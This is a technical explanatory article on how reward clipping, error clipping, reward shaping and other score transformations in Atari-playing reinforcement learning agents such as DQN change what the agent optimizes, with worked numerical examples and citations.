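# Reward clipping and score transformations in game-playing reinforcement learning agents

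## Game score, training reward and learned value

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a large total of a numerical signal, called the reward. Video games suit this research because they already keep score. But for most agents that learned to play Atari games, designers capped large rewards, rescaled rewards, or compressed the totals that the agent had to predict, rather than using the game's score unchanged. Good play earns about 20 points in one game and tens of thousands in another, and researchers wanted the same learning program and settings to work for both. Some of these changes also alter which way of playing earns the most reward, so an agent can earn a high training reward without playing as well as it could by the game's own score.

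DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN) set the pattern for later agents. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained it on seven games in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) and extended the work to 49 in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015). They trained a new network for each of the 49 games but kept the architecture, learning algorithm and settings the same. During training only, they also clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1.

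### From score to reward

Both papers used the Arcade Learning Environment, which Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) presented in *The Arcade Learning Environment*. It runs games on an emulator of the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The agent sends one of 18 inputs (nine joystick positions, each with or without the button) and receives the screen image 60 times per second of play. Code written for each game reads the accumulated score and detects when the game has ended. The reward at each time step is usually the change in score since the previous step. If the player shoots an alien worth 30 points, the reward at that step is 30; on most other steps it is 0.

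This number, before any changes, is the raw reward. An episode is one play of the game from reset to game over, and its raw rewards add up to the game score. Raw rewards can be negative. Bellemare and colleagues found that doing nothing beat all their learning agents in Double Dunk, Journey Escape and Tennis, because a player who refuses to play loses no points.

A state is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. In an Atari game, that is essentially the console's 128 bytes of memory, which the agent normally cannot see. DQN uses the last four screens instead, because one screen does not show which way a ball is moving. An action is one joystick input. DQN picks an action every fourth frame, or 15 times a second, and repeats it in between. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or a probability for each action.

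The return is the sum of rewards from a given step onward, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number no greater than 1, and DQN used 0.99. In a four-step episode with raw rewards 0, 10, 0 and 200, the return from the last step is 200. From the third step it is 0 + 0.99 × 200 = 198, from the second 10 + 0.99 × 198 = 206.02, and from the first 0 + 0.99 × 206.02 = 203.96, compared with a game score of 210. Discounting removes little here because the episode is short, but in real play, at 15 decisions a second, a reward about seven seconds away keeps 37% of its weight, and one 30 seconds away keeps about 1%.

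The action value, or Q-value, of an action in a state is the expected return after taking that action and then following a given policy. An optimal policy maximizes expected return from every state. An agent that knew the action values of an optimal policy could act optimally without planning, by choosing the action with the highest value in each state.

### Learning the values

Q-learning, the method underneath DQN, starts with arbitrary estimates of these optimal values and corrects them one step of play at a time. After the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, the update is

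$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

The target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action available next. The bracket, which is the target minus the current estimate, is the temporal-difference (TD) error. The learning rate α sets the fraction of this error corrected in each update. Suppose that at the second step of the episode above, the current estimate is 150 and the best estimate for the next state is already correct at 198. The target is then 206.02 and the TD error is 56.02, so with α = 0.1 the estimate rises to about 155.6.

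A table with one entry for every state is out of the question for Atari screens, so DQN uses a neural network with weights θ to estimate the values. It adjusts the weights to reduce the average squared TD error:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here θ⁻ is an older copy of the weights, which the program refreshes only at intervals so that the target does not shift with every update. The average is over steps drawn at random from a memory of recent play. The last step of an episode has no next state, so the target is r alone. Each update changes the weights in proportion to the learning rate, the TD error, and the sensitivity of the network's output to its weights.

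The scale of the score affects learning because weight changes are proportional to the error. Rewards in Pong range from −1 to 1, while a single ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can bring 1,600 points, as van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) note in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*. A new network typically outputs values near zero, so its first errors are about 1 in Pong and can be 1,600 in Ms. Pac-Man, and the weight changes differ by the same factor.

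Tabular learning can handle different score scales because each entry moves a fixed fraction of the way toward its own target, whatever the units. A neural network uses the same weights to compute the values of all states, and its output is a highly nonlinear function of those weights, so a very large correction for one screen can ruin the estimates for many others. Dividing the learning rate by 1,600 would protect the estimates in Ms. Pac-Man but make learning very slow in Pong. Van Hasselt and colleagues measured DQN-style gradients on 57 games with raw rewards and found that their sizes varied by more than six orders of magnitude.

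Tuning the learning rate separately for each game would defeat the purpose of a general learner, and it might not work. Values are sums, so their size depends on how often rewards come and on the discount factor, as well as on the size of each reward. For example, a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 100 when γ = 0.99. The scale also changes as the agent improves. *Return-based Scaling* (Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2021) shows losses that differ by as much as ten orders of magnitude between Atari games and that rise or fall substantially within a single game during training.

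*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2018) reports that nearly all agents built for the environment normalize rewards in some way. Some of the earliest agents divided every reward by the size of the first nonzero reward they received, on the assumption that it was typical.

### Three different numbers

The game score, the training reward and the learned value are easy to confuse. Researchers use the game score to judge the agent. The training reward is the reward the learning algorithm receives at each step, and it may differ from the raw reward. The learned value is the network's prediction of a discounted sum of training rewards.

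In the four-step episode, the game score is 210. Under DQN's rule the training rewards are 0, 1, 0 and 1, and a network that had learned perfectly would predict 1.96 at the start. This prediction is correct, but it estimates the return from the training rewards rather than the game score. The same gap appears in the Seaquest training curves that Mnih and colleagues published in 2015, where DQN's average score climbs into the thousands while its average predicted action value stays at 10 or below.

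The training objective would differ from the score even without reward transformations, because the score is an undiscounted sum of rewards and agents maximize a discounted one. Machado and colleagues justify this mismatch empirically, noting that agents generally score better when they train on the discounted sum. The 2015 version of DQN added another difference by ending a training episode whenever the player lost a life, while evaluation games continued. A gap between what an agent maximizes and how well it scores is therefore not necessarily due to reward transformation.

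### Where a transformation can act

Schaul and colleagues note that a designer can apply a scaling factor to rewards, targets, errors, losses, gradients, or the final weight updates. For a simple agent with a squared loss and plain gradient descent, many of these choices are equivalent. Their effects differ once the agent has other components, such as a cap on gradients, and differ much more when the transformation is not multiplication by a constant.

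- At the reward, a transformation changes the terms of the sum that the agent maximizes. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number leaves the ranking of policies alone. Shrinking large rewards more than small ones can reverse it.
- At the return or the target, the transformation acts on a total, after the rewards have already been added up in their original proportions. Whether the ranking survives depends on the function and on how the algorithm converts between the original and the transformed scale.
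- At the TD error, division by a positive constant amounts to a change of learning rate. An error of zero is still zero, so learning settles on the same values. Capping large errors is less innocent when outcomes are random, because a rare big reward then pulls the estimate up by less than its size warrants.
- At the loss, a constant factor again changes the speed of learning. If one network learns several things at once, it also changes how much each of them counts.

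The point at which a designer transforms rewards can change which option scores higher. Suppose an agent can collect either one reward of 100 or four rewards of 16, with no discounting and no chance involved. The single reward has the higher raw total, 100 to 64. If the designer takes the square root of every reward before adding them up, the four small rewards have the higher total, 16 to 10. If the designer takes the square root of each total instead, the single reward is higher again, 10 to 8.

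### Comparing scores across games

Researchers also transform the score after training, to compare results between games. This step never reaches the agent and has no effect on its incentives, but almost every result in the field comes in this form. The human-normalized score is

$$\text{human-normalized score} = \frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{random player's score}}{\text{human's score} - \text{random player's score}}$$

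so that random play gets 0% and the human reference gets 100%. Some papers take the absolute value of the denominator, which keeps better play from lowering the result in a game where the human did worse than random. The human in the 2015 DQN paper was a professional games tester, who had about two hours of practice on each game and then played around 20 episodes of at most five minutes, with the sound off.

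The table below lists all the 2013 scores from Mnih and colleagues, and the last column applies the formula to them.

| Game | Random | Human | DQN | Human-normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 31 | 168 | 560% |
| Pong | −20.4 | −3 | 20 | 232% |
| Enduro | 0 | 368 | 470 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 7,456 | 4,092 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 3,690 | 581 | 11% |
| Q*bert | 157 | 18,900 | 1,952 | 10% |
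| Seaquest | 110 | 28,010 | 1,705 | 6% |

DQN's mean human-normalized score is 143% and its median is 53%, so it was well above the human player by the mean but only about half as good by the median. Breakout accounts for much of the difference, and without it the mean drops to 73%. The median, however, can hide poor results. It would still be 53% if DQN had scored no better than random in Space Invaders, Q*bert and Seaquest.

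When Bellemare and colleagues introduced the benchmark, one method already looked far better than its rivals on average, entirely because of a single game, Zaxxon. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) notes that researchers can raise the median by tuning an agent for the games near it, while the mean stays poor. The choice of summary statistic matters in studies of reward transformations because a transformation may greatly change scores on a few games and barely affect the rest.

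In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses it to summarize human-normalized scores.

No method of averaging can make up for a weak human baseline, however. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) reports that human world records have a median of 4,400% and a mean of 99,300% on the usual scale. Rainbow, an agent that combined several improvements to DQN, had reached a median of 200% and a mean of 800%. A score above 100% means that the agent beat one person with limited practice, which is well short of mastering the game.

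## Clipping every reward to plus or minus one

DQN earned its 2013 scores without ever training on a reward larger than 1. Mnih and colleagues describe the change in a few lines. During training, they set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 and left rewards of 0 alone. The 2015 version of DQN kept the rule. For a raw reward r, the training reward is

$$\operatorname{clip}(r) = \max(-1, \min(1, r))$$

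which is the value nearest to r in the interval from −1 to 1. Atari rewards are whole numbers, so the result is always −1, 0 or 1. An alien worth 30 points and a bonus worth 5,000 both become 1.

### Why DQN's designers clipped rewards

Mnih and colleagues wanted to use one learning rate for all the games, and they write that clipping "limits the scale of the error derivatives". These are the derivatives of the loss with respect to the network's output, and for a squared loss they are proportional to the TD error. With clipping, a new network's first error for eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man is about 1, the same as for scoring a point in Pong.

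Clipping also limits the errors later in training. If rewards are at most 1 and γ = 0.99, the return cannot exceed 100 in any game. Without clipping, the largest possible return depends on the game's scoring, and a designer would have to know that maximum in advance to choose a safe learning rate.

Values still differ a lot between games within this limit, because clipping does not change how often rewards come. In a game that gives a reward at every step, values approach 100, while in a game that gives one every 500 steps, they stay close to 0 most of the time. Van Hasselt and colleagues found that typical gradient sizes for 95% of the games still spanned almost four orders of magnitude with clipping, compared with more than six without it.

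Mnih and colleagues also warn in the 2013 paper that clipping could hurt performance because the agent "cannot differentiate between rewards of different magnitude". Neither DQN paper reports a run on raw rewards that would show how much clipping hurts performance. In 2016, van Hasselt and colleagues noted that no published improvement to DQN had addressed reward clipping or explicitly discussed its effect on performance or behavior.

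The learning algorithm in the 2015 paper received clipped rewards, but the paper's list of the prior knowledge its experiments relied on can mislead readers on this point. The list includes the game score, "with no modification", along with the fact that the inputs are images, the number of available actions and the count of remaining lives. The quoted phrase is accurate only for the score that the emulator supplies and the score that the researchers report. Van Hasselt and colleagues argue that clipping is itself prior knowledge, because it assumes that scoring often is about as useful as scoring a lot.

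### A count of scoring steps

Clipping changes what the agent maximizes, and in games that never take points away the new objective is easy to write down. The training reward is 1 on any step where the score goes up and 0 on every other step. The return becomes

$$G^{\text{clip}}_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k \,\mathbf{1}[\,r_{t+k} > 0\,]$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. Taking the expectation gives the action value under a policy π:

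$$Q^{\text{clip}}(s,a) = \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k \, P(\,r_{t+k} > 0 \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a,\ \pi\,)$$

Clipping removes differences in reward size, so the expected return depends only on the probability of scoring at each future step. The agent maximizes the expected discounted number of steps on which it scores. In games that also take points away, it maximizes the expected difference between the discounted number of steps with a gain and the discounted number with a loss.

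Suppose an agent has 100 steps and must choose between two ways of playing. One earns 10 points every 5 steps, and the other earns 1,000 points every 50 steps.

| | 10 points every 5 steps | 1,000 points every 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring steps | 20 | 2 |
| Raw total | 200 | 2,000 |
| Clipped total | 20 | 2 |
| Raw return, γ = 0.99 | 124 | 981 |
| Clipped return, γ = 0.99 | 12.4 | 0.98 |

The second way scores ten times as many points in the game but earns only a tenth of the training reward. Discounting changes the ratios but reverses neither ranking. Raising each of the second way's rewards to a million points would not help, because their clipped total would still be 2. More training would not help either, because an agent that learned the clipped values perfectly would always choose the 200 points.

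The score in such a game equals the number of scoring steps times the average number of points per scoring step. Clipping keeps only the number of scoring steps. Whether that matters depends on how much the average varies between the policies the agent could learn. If better players of a shooting game mostly hit more targets of the same kinds, the average hardly changes, and the count is a good substitute for the score. It can be a very poor one if they go after different kinds of targets.

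Losses are clipped the same way, so losing 1 point and losing 1,000 points both give a training reward of −1. An agent would therefore rather lose 1,000 points once than lose 1 point twice. It would also accept a large loss for a few small gains. A policy that gains 1 point three times and then loses 1,000 has a raw total of −997 and a clipped total of 2. Doing nothing has a total of 0 on both scales, so an agent trained on clipped rewards would prefer the policy that loses 997 points.

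*Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) gives an even simpler example, a version of the game Bowling in which each episode is a single throw. The raw reward is the number of pins hit. After clipping, any throw that hits at least one pin earns the maximum reward of 1, so every policy that hits at least one pin is optimal, and the agent has no reason to learn to knock down all ten.

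If the outcome of a throw is uncertain, clipping can give the better throw a lower expected training reward, because that reward is the probability of hitting at least one pin. Suppose one throw knocks down all ten pins 90% of the time and otherwise rolls into the gutter, while a cautious throw always hits one pin. The first averages 9 pins and the second 1, but their expected training rewards are 0.9 and 1, so the agent should choose the cautious throw.

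### When clipping is harmless

Clipping cannot change the best policy in a game where every nonzero reward has the same size. If each raw reward is c, 0 or −c, with c at least 1, then clip(r) = r/c on every step. This divides every return by c, so the ranking of policies stays the same. In Pong, c is 1, so clipping does nothing. In a game where every target is worth 100 points and nothing else affects the score, clipping divides all rewards by 100, much as a designer would have done by hand.

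Clipping can change which action is best when gains and losses differ in size. Suppose a hit earns 1 point, a miss loses 5, and the agent hits 70% of the time. A shot is then worth 0.7 − 1.5 = −0.8 points on average, so the agent should not shoot. After clipping, the same shot is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so an agent maximizing the clipped reward should shoot.

Clipping does no harm when all rewards are the same size, or when the policy that scores most often also scores the most points. In the conference version of their paper, van Hasselt and colleagues call clipping "a fairly reasonable heuristic in Atari" but warn that it does not carry over to many other domains. Its effects vary even within Atari. In Ms. Pac-Man, clipping makes a ghost worth the same as a pellet, but in Time Pilot, the agent trained on clipped rewards scored higher than one trained on the full rewards.

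### Adding up frames before clipping

The new objective counts the agent's decisions rather than events in the game. Each decision normally covers four frames, and the score can change on any of them. The software therefore has to combine four raw rewards into one training reward, and the result depends on whether it clips them before or after adding them up.

| Raw rewards on four frames | Add, then clip | Clip, then add |
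|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10, 10, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 1 | 4 |
| 100, 0, −1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0, −100 | −1 | 0 |

Rewards from skipped frames are usually added together before clipping. Most researchers apply both steps through wrappers, layers of code that alter the information passing between the game and the agent. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) already referred to a "standard set of environment wrappers" that included a frame skip of 4 and rewards clipped to [−1, 1]. In *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.atari_wrappers*, part of the widely used Stable-Baselines3 library of reinforcement learning algorithms, one wrapper repeats the chosen action for four frames and adds up the rewards, and the last wrapper in the sequence clips the total. Clipping is on by default but can be switched off. The *Atari* documentation page for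 EnvPool, a program that runs many games in parallel, also lists frame skipping before reward clipping and describes the order as the same as in OpenAI Baselines, an earlier collection of reference code.

When the rewards from the four frames of each decision are added before clipping, the agent gets a higher return by spreading its points over several decisions. Suppose it can destroy three aliens, worth 10 points each, either in one decision or one at a time over three successive decisions. With a discount factor of 0.99, destroying them together gives a slightly higher raw return (30 versus 29.7), but destroying them one at a time gives almost three times the clipped return (2.97 versus 1).

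Four frames last only a fifteenth of a second, and in most games the agent probably has few chances to exploit this. It could matter more where one action triggers several scoring events, or where the game adds a bonus to the score gradually. A bonus of 1,000 points that arrives all at once gives a training reward of 1. If the game's display counts up the same bonus by 10 points per frame, the count lasts 100 frames, or 25 decisions, and gives a total training reward of 25.

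Clipping is harmless when all nonzero rewards have the same size, but with frame skipping this must hold for the rewards summed over each decision, not just for single events. Even if every alien is worth 10 points, the agent can destroy two within one decision, for a summed reward of 20 before clipping. The objective also depends slightly on the number of frames skipped. Mnih and colleagues used three frames instead of four for Space Invaders because the blinking lasers became invisible with four. The agent therefore made 20 decisions per second instead of 15, and could receive up to 20 units of training reward per second.

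### Sign and clip in the code

Programs differ in the function they apply. The wrapper in Stable-Baselines3 replaces each reward with its sign (1 if positive, −1 if negative, 0 if zero), following the wording of the 2013 paper. DeepMind's program for the 2015 experiments, *DQN 3.0*, instead applies an upper and a lower limit, as in the formula at the start of this section. The two functions give identical results for whole-number rewards, so the difference does not affect Atari scores.

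Limiting rewards to the range from −1 to 1 and taking their sign give different results for fractional rewards. A reward of 0.05 stays at 0.05 under the limits but becomes 1 under the sign function, which also makes a time penalty of −0.01 per step as large as any other loss. Fractional rewards do occur in work on Atari. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* trains agents on a reward predicted by a second network, which learns from people's choices between short clips of play, and scales these predictions to a standard deviation of 0.05. Limits of −1 and 1 would leave nearly all of them unchanged, while the sign function would keep only whether each was positive, negative or zero.

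The *DQN 3.0* code clips each reward before storing the step in the memory of recent play, so later updates cannot recover the original reward. The code can also optionally divide rewards by the largest one seen so far, but it records that maximum after clipping. When the upper limit is 1, the maximum is therefore always 1 and the division has no effect.

The raw score influences the final agent only by helping to select which network is saved. At intervals, the program pauses training, lets the agent play with 5% random actions, and calculates the average raw score per episode. Whenever this average beats all earlier ones, the program saves a copy of the network as the best so far. The training updates still use only clipped rewards, so if every network has learned to collect small rewards, the program can only select the highest-scoring of them.

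### Clipping errors instead of rewards

The 2015 version of DQN also clips the TD error to the range from −1 to 1, a step readers often confuse with reward clipping. Reward clipping changes r before the algorithm calculates the target and the TD error, and error clipping limits the TD error afterward. The 2013 paper describes a plain squared loss and does not mention error clipping. In *DQN 3.0*, the two steps have separate settings and are in different parts of the program.

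Error clipping is equivalent to replacing the squared loss with the Huber loss, which Pohlen and colleagues write for a TD error x as

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}x^2 & \text{if } |x| \le 1 \\ |x| - \tfrac{1}{2} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The slope of this function equals the error when the error is between −1 and 1. It is −1 for errors below that range and 1 for errors above it. Because updates depend on the slope, an error of 500 changes the weights no more than an error of 1 does.

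The Huber loss behaves like the squared loss for small errors and like the absolute-value loss for large ones. If the outcome of an action is certain, using the Huber loss instead of the squared loss affects only the speed of learning, because the estimate keeps moving until the error is zero. If outcomes are random, the estimate can settle on the wrong value. The squared loss is smallest when the estimate equals the mean of the targets, while the absolute-value loss is smallest at the median, which ignores how far away the extreme outcomes are.

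Take an action that ends the episode and pays 10 points with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. Its mean reward is 1. Let q be the current estimate, somewhere between 0 and 1. In nine cases out of ten the reward is 0 and the error is −q. In the tenth case the error is 10 − q, which is more than 1, so the algorithm reduces it to 1. The estimate stops moving, on average, when these pulls cancel out:

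$$0.1 \times 1 - 0.9 \times q = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = \tfrac{1}{9} \approx 0.11$$

The agent estimates the action's value at about a ninth of its true value. If the prize were 10,000 points, the mean would be 1,000, but the agent's estimate would be the same.

The next table compares the two kinds of clipping, each applied alone, for several actions that end the episode.

| Reward | Mean | Value with reward clipping | Value with error clipping |
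|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for certain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 with probability 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 10 with probability 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| 10 with probability 0.9 | 9 | 0.9 | 9.89 |
| 10 for certain | 10 | 1 | 10 |

Reward clipping gives a guaranteed reward of 10 the same value as a guaranteed reward of 1. Error clipping preserves the difference but distorts the value of uncertain rewards. An agent trained with error clipping undervalues a large reward that comes rarely, so it prefers a guaranteed 1 to a 20% chance of 10. It also overvalues a large reward that usually comes, because clipping reduces the influence of the occasional failure.

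Error clipping alone would be a poor substitute for reward clipping, because it makes large values very slow to learn. Suppose a table entry starts at 0, the correct value is 1,600 and the learning rate is 0.1. With a squared loss, each update removes a tenth of the remaining error, so the estimate comes within 1 point of the correct value after about 70 updates. With the error limited to 1, each update adds only 0.1, so getting that close takes 15,990 updates.

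In the original DQN, reward clipping prevents much of the bias that error clipping would otherwise cause. In the one-step example, clipping the prize from 10 to 1 keeps every error within the limit of 1, so the estimate settles at 0.1, the correct mean of the clipped reward. The bias can return when an action leads to very different futures. If an action has a 10% chance of reaching a state with a discounted value of 20 and otherwise ends the game, its mean value is 2, but the Huber loss again leads to an estimate of 0.11. Such gaps are possible because values can reach 100 even when rewards are clipped.

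The bias matters more with raw rewards, because errors larger than 1 are then common. An agent trained with only reward clipping removed would still undervalue rare large rewards, which are often the ones whose size clipping had hidden. Van Hasselt and colleagues switched off both kinds of clipping in their unclipped runs. Pohlen and colleagues kept the Huber loss with unclipped rewards but applied it to compressed values, which makes the errors smaller.

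## Which changes to rewards and returns keep the optimal policy

Clipping doesn't change the optimal policy in Pong, but it can in a game whose rewards differ in size. For most other changes to rewards, a short proof or a small counterexample is enough to show whether the optimal policy stays the same.

Let J(π) be the expected return of a policy π from the start of an episode. A change to the rewards is policy-preserving if exactly the same policies are optimal before and after it. Under a stricter standard, the change must also keep the order of all the other policies. For example, if three policies have J(π) values of 10, 5 and 1, and a change turns these into 10, 1 and 5, the first policy is still optimal but the other two have swapped ranks.

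### Multiplying by a constant and adding one

If a designer multiplies every reward by the same positive number c, the constant comes out of the sum:

$$G'_t = c\,r_t + \gamma c\,r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 c\,r_{t+2} + \dots = c\,G_t$$

Multiplying every reward by a positive constant c multiplies all expected returns and action values by c, so the optimal policy and the ranking of all policies stay the same. A negative c would reverse the ranking, and c = 0 would make all policies equally good. The proof only holds if c is the same at every step. For example, dividing the rewards on level 2 of a game by a larger number than those on level 1 can change the best policy, because it makes time on level 1 relatively more valuable.

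Adding a constant b to every reward doesn't change the optimal policy if play never ends. The return then rises by b + γb + γ²b + …, which equals b/(1 − γ) whatever the agent does. With b = 1 and γ = 0.99, every policy's return rises by 100. The optimal policy also stays the same if all episodes have the same length. But if the agent's choices affect the length of the episode, a positive constant rewards the agent for taking more time.

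Suppose an agent can end the game now for 10 points or play 20 more steps for 5 points at the end.

| | End now for 10 | 20 more steps for 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 10 | 5 |
| 1 added per step | 11 | 25 |
| Original rewards, γ = 0.99 | 10 | 4.1 |
| 1 added per step, γ = 0.99 | 11 | 22.3 |

Without discounting, any bonus above 5/19 (about 0.26) per step reverses the preference. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes a task that ends when the agent reaches a goal. If a constant shift makes the reward for each step positive, every optimal policy avoids the goal. The paper also notes that such a shift does not affect comparisons between clips of equal length, because both gain the same amount. A reward learned from people's choices between such clips can therefore fit those choices perfectly and still be off by a constant that changes the optimal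 policy.

Atari games end when the player runs out of lives, so adding a positive constant to the reward at every step favors survival, and adding a negative one favors a quick death. Standardizing rewards by subtracting their average is therefore risky. Suppose the average is 0.5 per step, and from some position the agent can score only 1 point every four steps. After the subtraction it loses 0.25 per step on average, so it should end the game as soon as it can, even though playing on would earn more points.

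### Potential-based shaping

Designers often add rewards for progress, because an agent may otherwise wander for a long time before it scores. Suppose a maze has a room B next to the exit, and the designer gives the agent 10 points each time it enters B from the neighboring room A. The agent can walk back and forth between A and B forever, for a discounted return of about 500 when γ = 0.99. If the reward for exiting is smaller, the optimal policy is to stay in the maze forever.

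In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell identified a form of extra reward that rules out such loops. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, restate it. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to the reward for moving from s to s′ the amount

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over the first n steps of play, the discounted sum of these extra rewards is

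$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \gamma^k\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\big] = \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of each state in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, both times with the same discount, so it cancels. If play continues forever and the potentials are bounded, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so the policies' ranking stays the same. The same argument from any later state shows that each action value Q(s, a) becomes Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Subtracting the same number from the values of all actions in a state does not change which action is best.

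In the maze, let Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10. Entering B now gives a reward of 9.9, and leaving it gives −10. Because the −10 comes one step later, it is worth −9.9 at the moment of entering, and the two rewards cancel. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that the individual steps of a loop can still carry rewards. Only their discounted total is the same for every policy.

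In a game that ends, γⁿΦ(sₙ) does not vanish, and the agent may be able to choose the final state. Suppose one exit gives a reward of 10 and has a potential of 0, while another gives a reward of 5 and has a potential of 20. From a neighboring state with a potential of 0, and with γ = 0.99, shaping adds 19.8 to the second exit, raising its total to 24.8, compared with 10 for the first. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) credits Grześ (2017) with the usual remedy, which is to give every terminal state a potential of 0. The paper's own method drops this condition in some training tasks to strengthen the effect of shaping on learning speed, but this no longer preserves the optimal policy in those tasks.

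Setting the terminal potential to 0 also makes a bonus of 1 per step harmless. Gleave and colleagues note that adding a constant b to every reward is the same as shaping with a potential of b/(γ − 1) in every state. For b = 1 and γ = 0.99, this potential is −100. If the terminal state has a potential of 0 instead, shaping adds 100 to the reward on the last step rather than 1. That 100 is what a bonus of 1 per step would be worth if it continued forever. Every episode's discounted return then rises by exactly 100, however long the episode lasts. In the example from the table, ending now is worth 110 and playing on is worth 104.1, so ending now is again the better choice.

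Shaping can change rewards greatly without changing the optimal policy. Suppose Φ(s) is the optimal value of each state, and the four-step episode with raw rewards 0, 10, 0 and 200 is the best possible play. The potentials are then 203.96, 206.02, 198 and 200, and all four shaped rewards are 0. The third, for example, is 0 + 0.99 × 200 − 198. Clipping would reduce the 200 only to 1, but it can change the optimal policy. With the shaped rewards, a suboptimal action would get a negative reward on average. *On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the normal form of a reward function. An agent with such rewards could play perfectly by looking one step ahead, but the designer would need to know the optimal values to construct them.

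Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that an added reward must have the potential form to guarantee that the optimal policy is kept in every game. Gleave and colleagues state that for any other kind of added reward, there is some environment and some original reward for which none of the old optimal policies remains optimal. Within a single game, many other additions preserve the optimal policy. For example, a designer can take 5 points off a move that no optimal policy ever makes without changing which policies are optimal. In another game, where the same move is the best one by 3 points, that penalty would change the optimal policy.

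A bonus added without checking that it has the potential-based form may change the optimal policy. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) does not claim that its generated rewards preserve the optimal policy, because nothing constrains them to that form. The paper warns that repeated bonuses can favor longer episodes. A bonus given once for reaching a milestone cannot accumulate this way, but it can still change which behavior is best.

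### Functions of each reward

Clipping applies one increasing function to each reward separately. Taking square roots does too, and it can also reverse a preference between two reward sequences, even in a deterministic environment. The rewards 1, 1, 1 have a smaller sum than 0, 0, 5 (3 versus 5), but their square roots have a larger sum (3 versus 2.24).

The same reversal is possible with any increasing function g that keeps 0 at 0, unless g multiplies all rewards by the same factor. Take two positive reward sizes a and b, and compare m rewards of size a with n rewards of size b, without discounting. The raw total favors the rewards of size a when

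$$\frac{m}{n} > \frac{b}{a}$$

and the transformed total favors them when

$$\frac{m}{n} > \frac{g(b)}{g(a)}$$

If g changes a and b by different factors, the two thresholds differ, and for any m/n between them the two options rank differently by original total than by transformed total. For square roots of 1 and 5, the thresholds are 5 and 2.24, and the example above has m/n = 3. For clipped rewards of 10 and 1,000, the thresholds are 100 and 1, so the agent that could score 10 points 20 times or 1,000 points twice chose the 200 points. Comparing a mix of gains and losses with doing nothing shows the same for negative rewards. Multiplication by a positive constant is therefore the only function of this kind that keeps the optimal policy in every game.

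A given game may never offer the agent a choice that falls between the thresholds. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves a corresponding result for the ranking of all possible stretches of play by return. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number preserves this ranking in every environment. Only an increasing function of the rewards that keeps 0 at 0 can preserve it, leaving aside rewards for impossible moves, and the number of such functions that preserve it depends on the environment.

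With discounting, applying a function to each reward also changes how long the agent should wait for a larger one. When γ = 0.99, a reward of 2 is worth more than an immediate reward of 1 if it is at most 68 steps away. If the designer replaces each reward with its square root, the later reward becomes 1.41 and is worth more only up to 34 steps away. Compressing rewards therefore shifts the optimal policy toward smaller, earlier rewards, even if each episode contains a single reward.

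The function can also make the agent more patient. In *General non-linear Bellman equations*, van Hasselt, Quan and colleagues (2019) use an exponential function of the reward to imitate hyperbolic discounting, a model of human and animal choice that gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + kt). For k = 0.1, a reward of 5 that comes 20 steps later is worth 1.67, more than an immediate reward of 1. Under ordinary discounting with γ = 0.9, the later reward is worth only 0.61. Their function raises it to about 8.2 and leaves the immediate reward at 1, so the agent waits, as a hyperbolic discounter would. The match is exact for episodes with one reward at the end but fails when rewards are frequent or random.

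### Functions of the whole return

A designer can instead apply an increasing function h once, to the whole return. If outcomes are certain, this preserves every preference, because h(G₁) > h(G₂) exactly when G₁ > G₂.

This guarantee can fail when returns are random, because the agent maximizes an average, and the average of h(G) can rank options differently from the average of G. For example, a 50% chance of 10 and otherwise nothing has a higher average return than a certain 4 (5 versus 4), but if h is the square root, its average h(G) is lower (about 1.58 versus 2).

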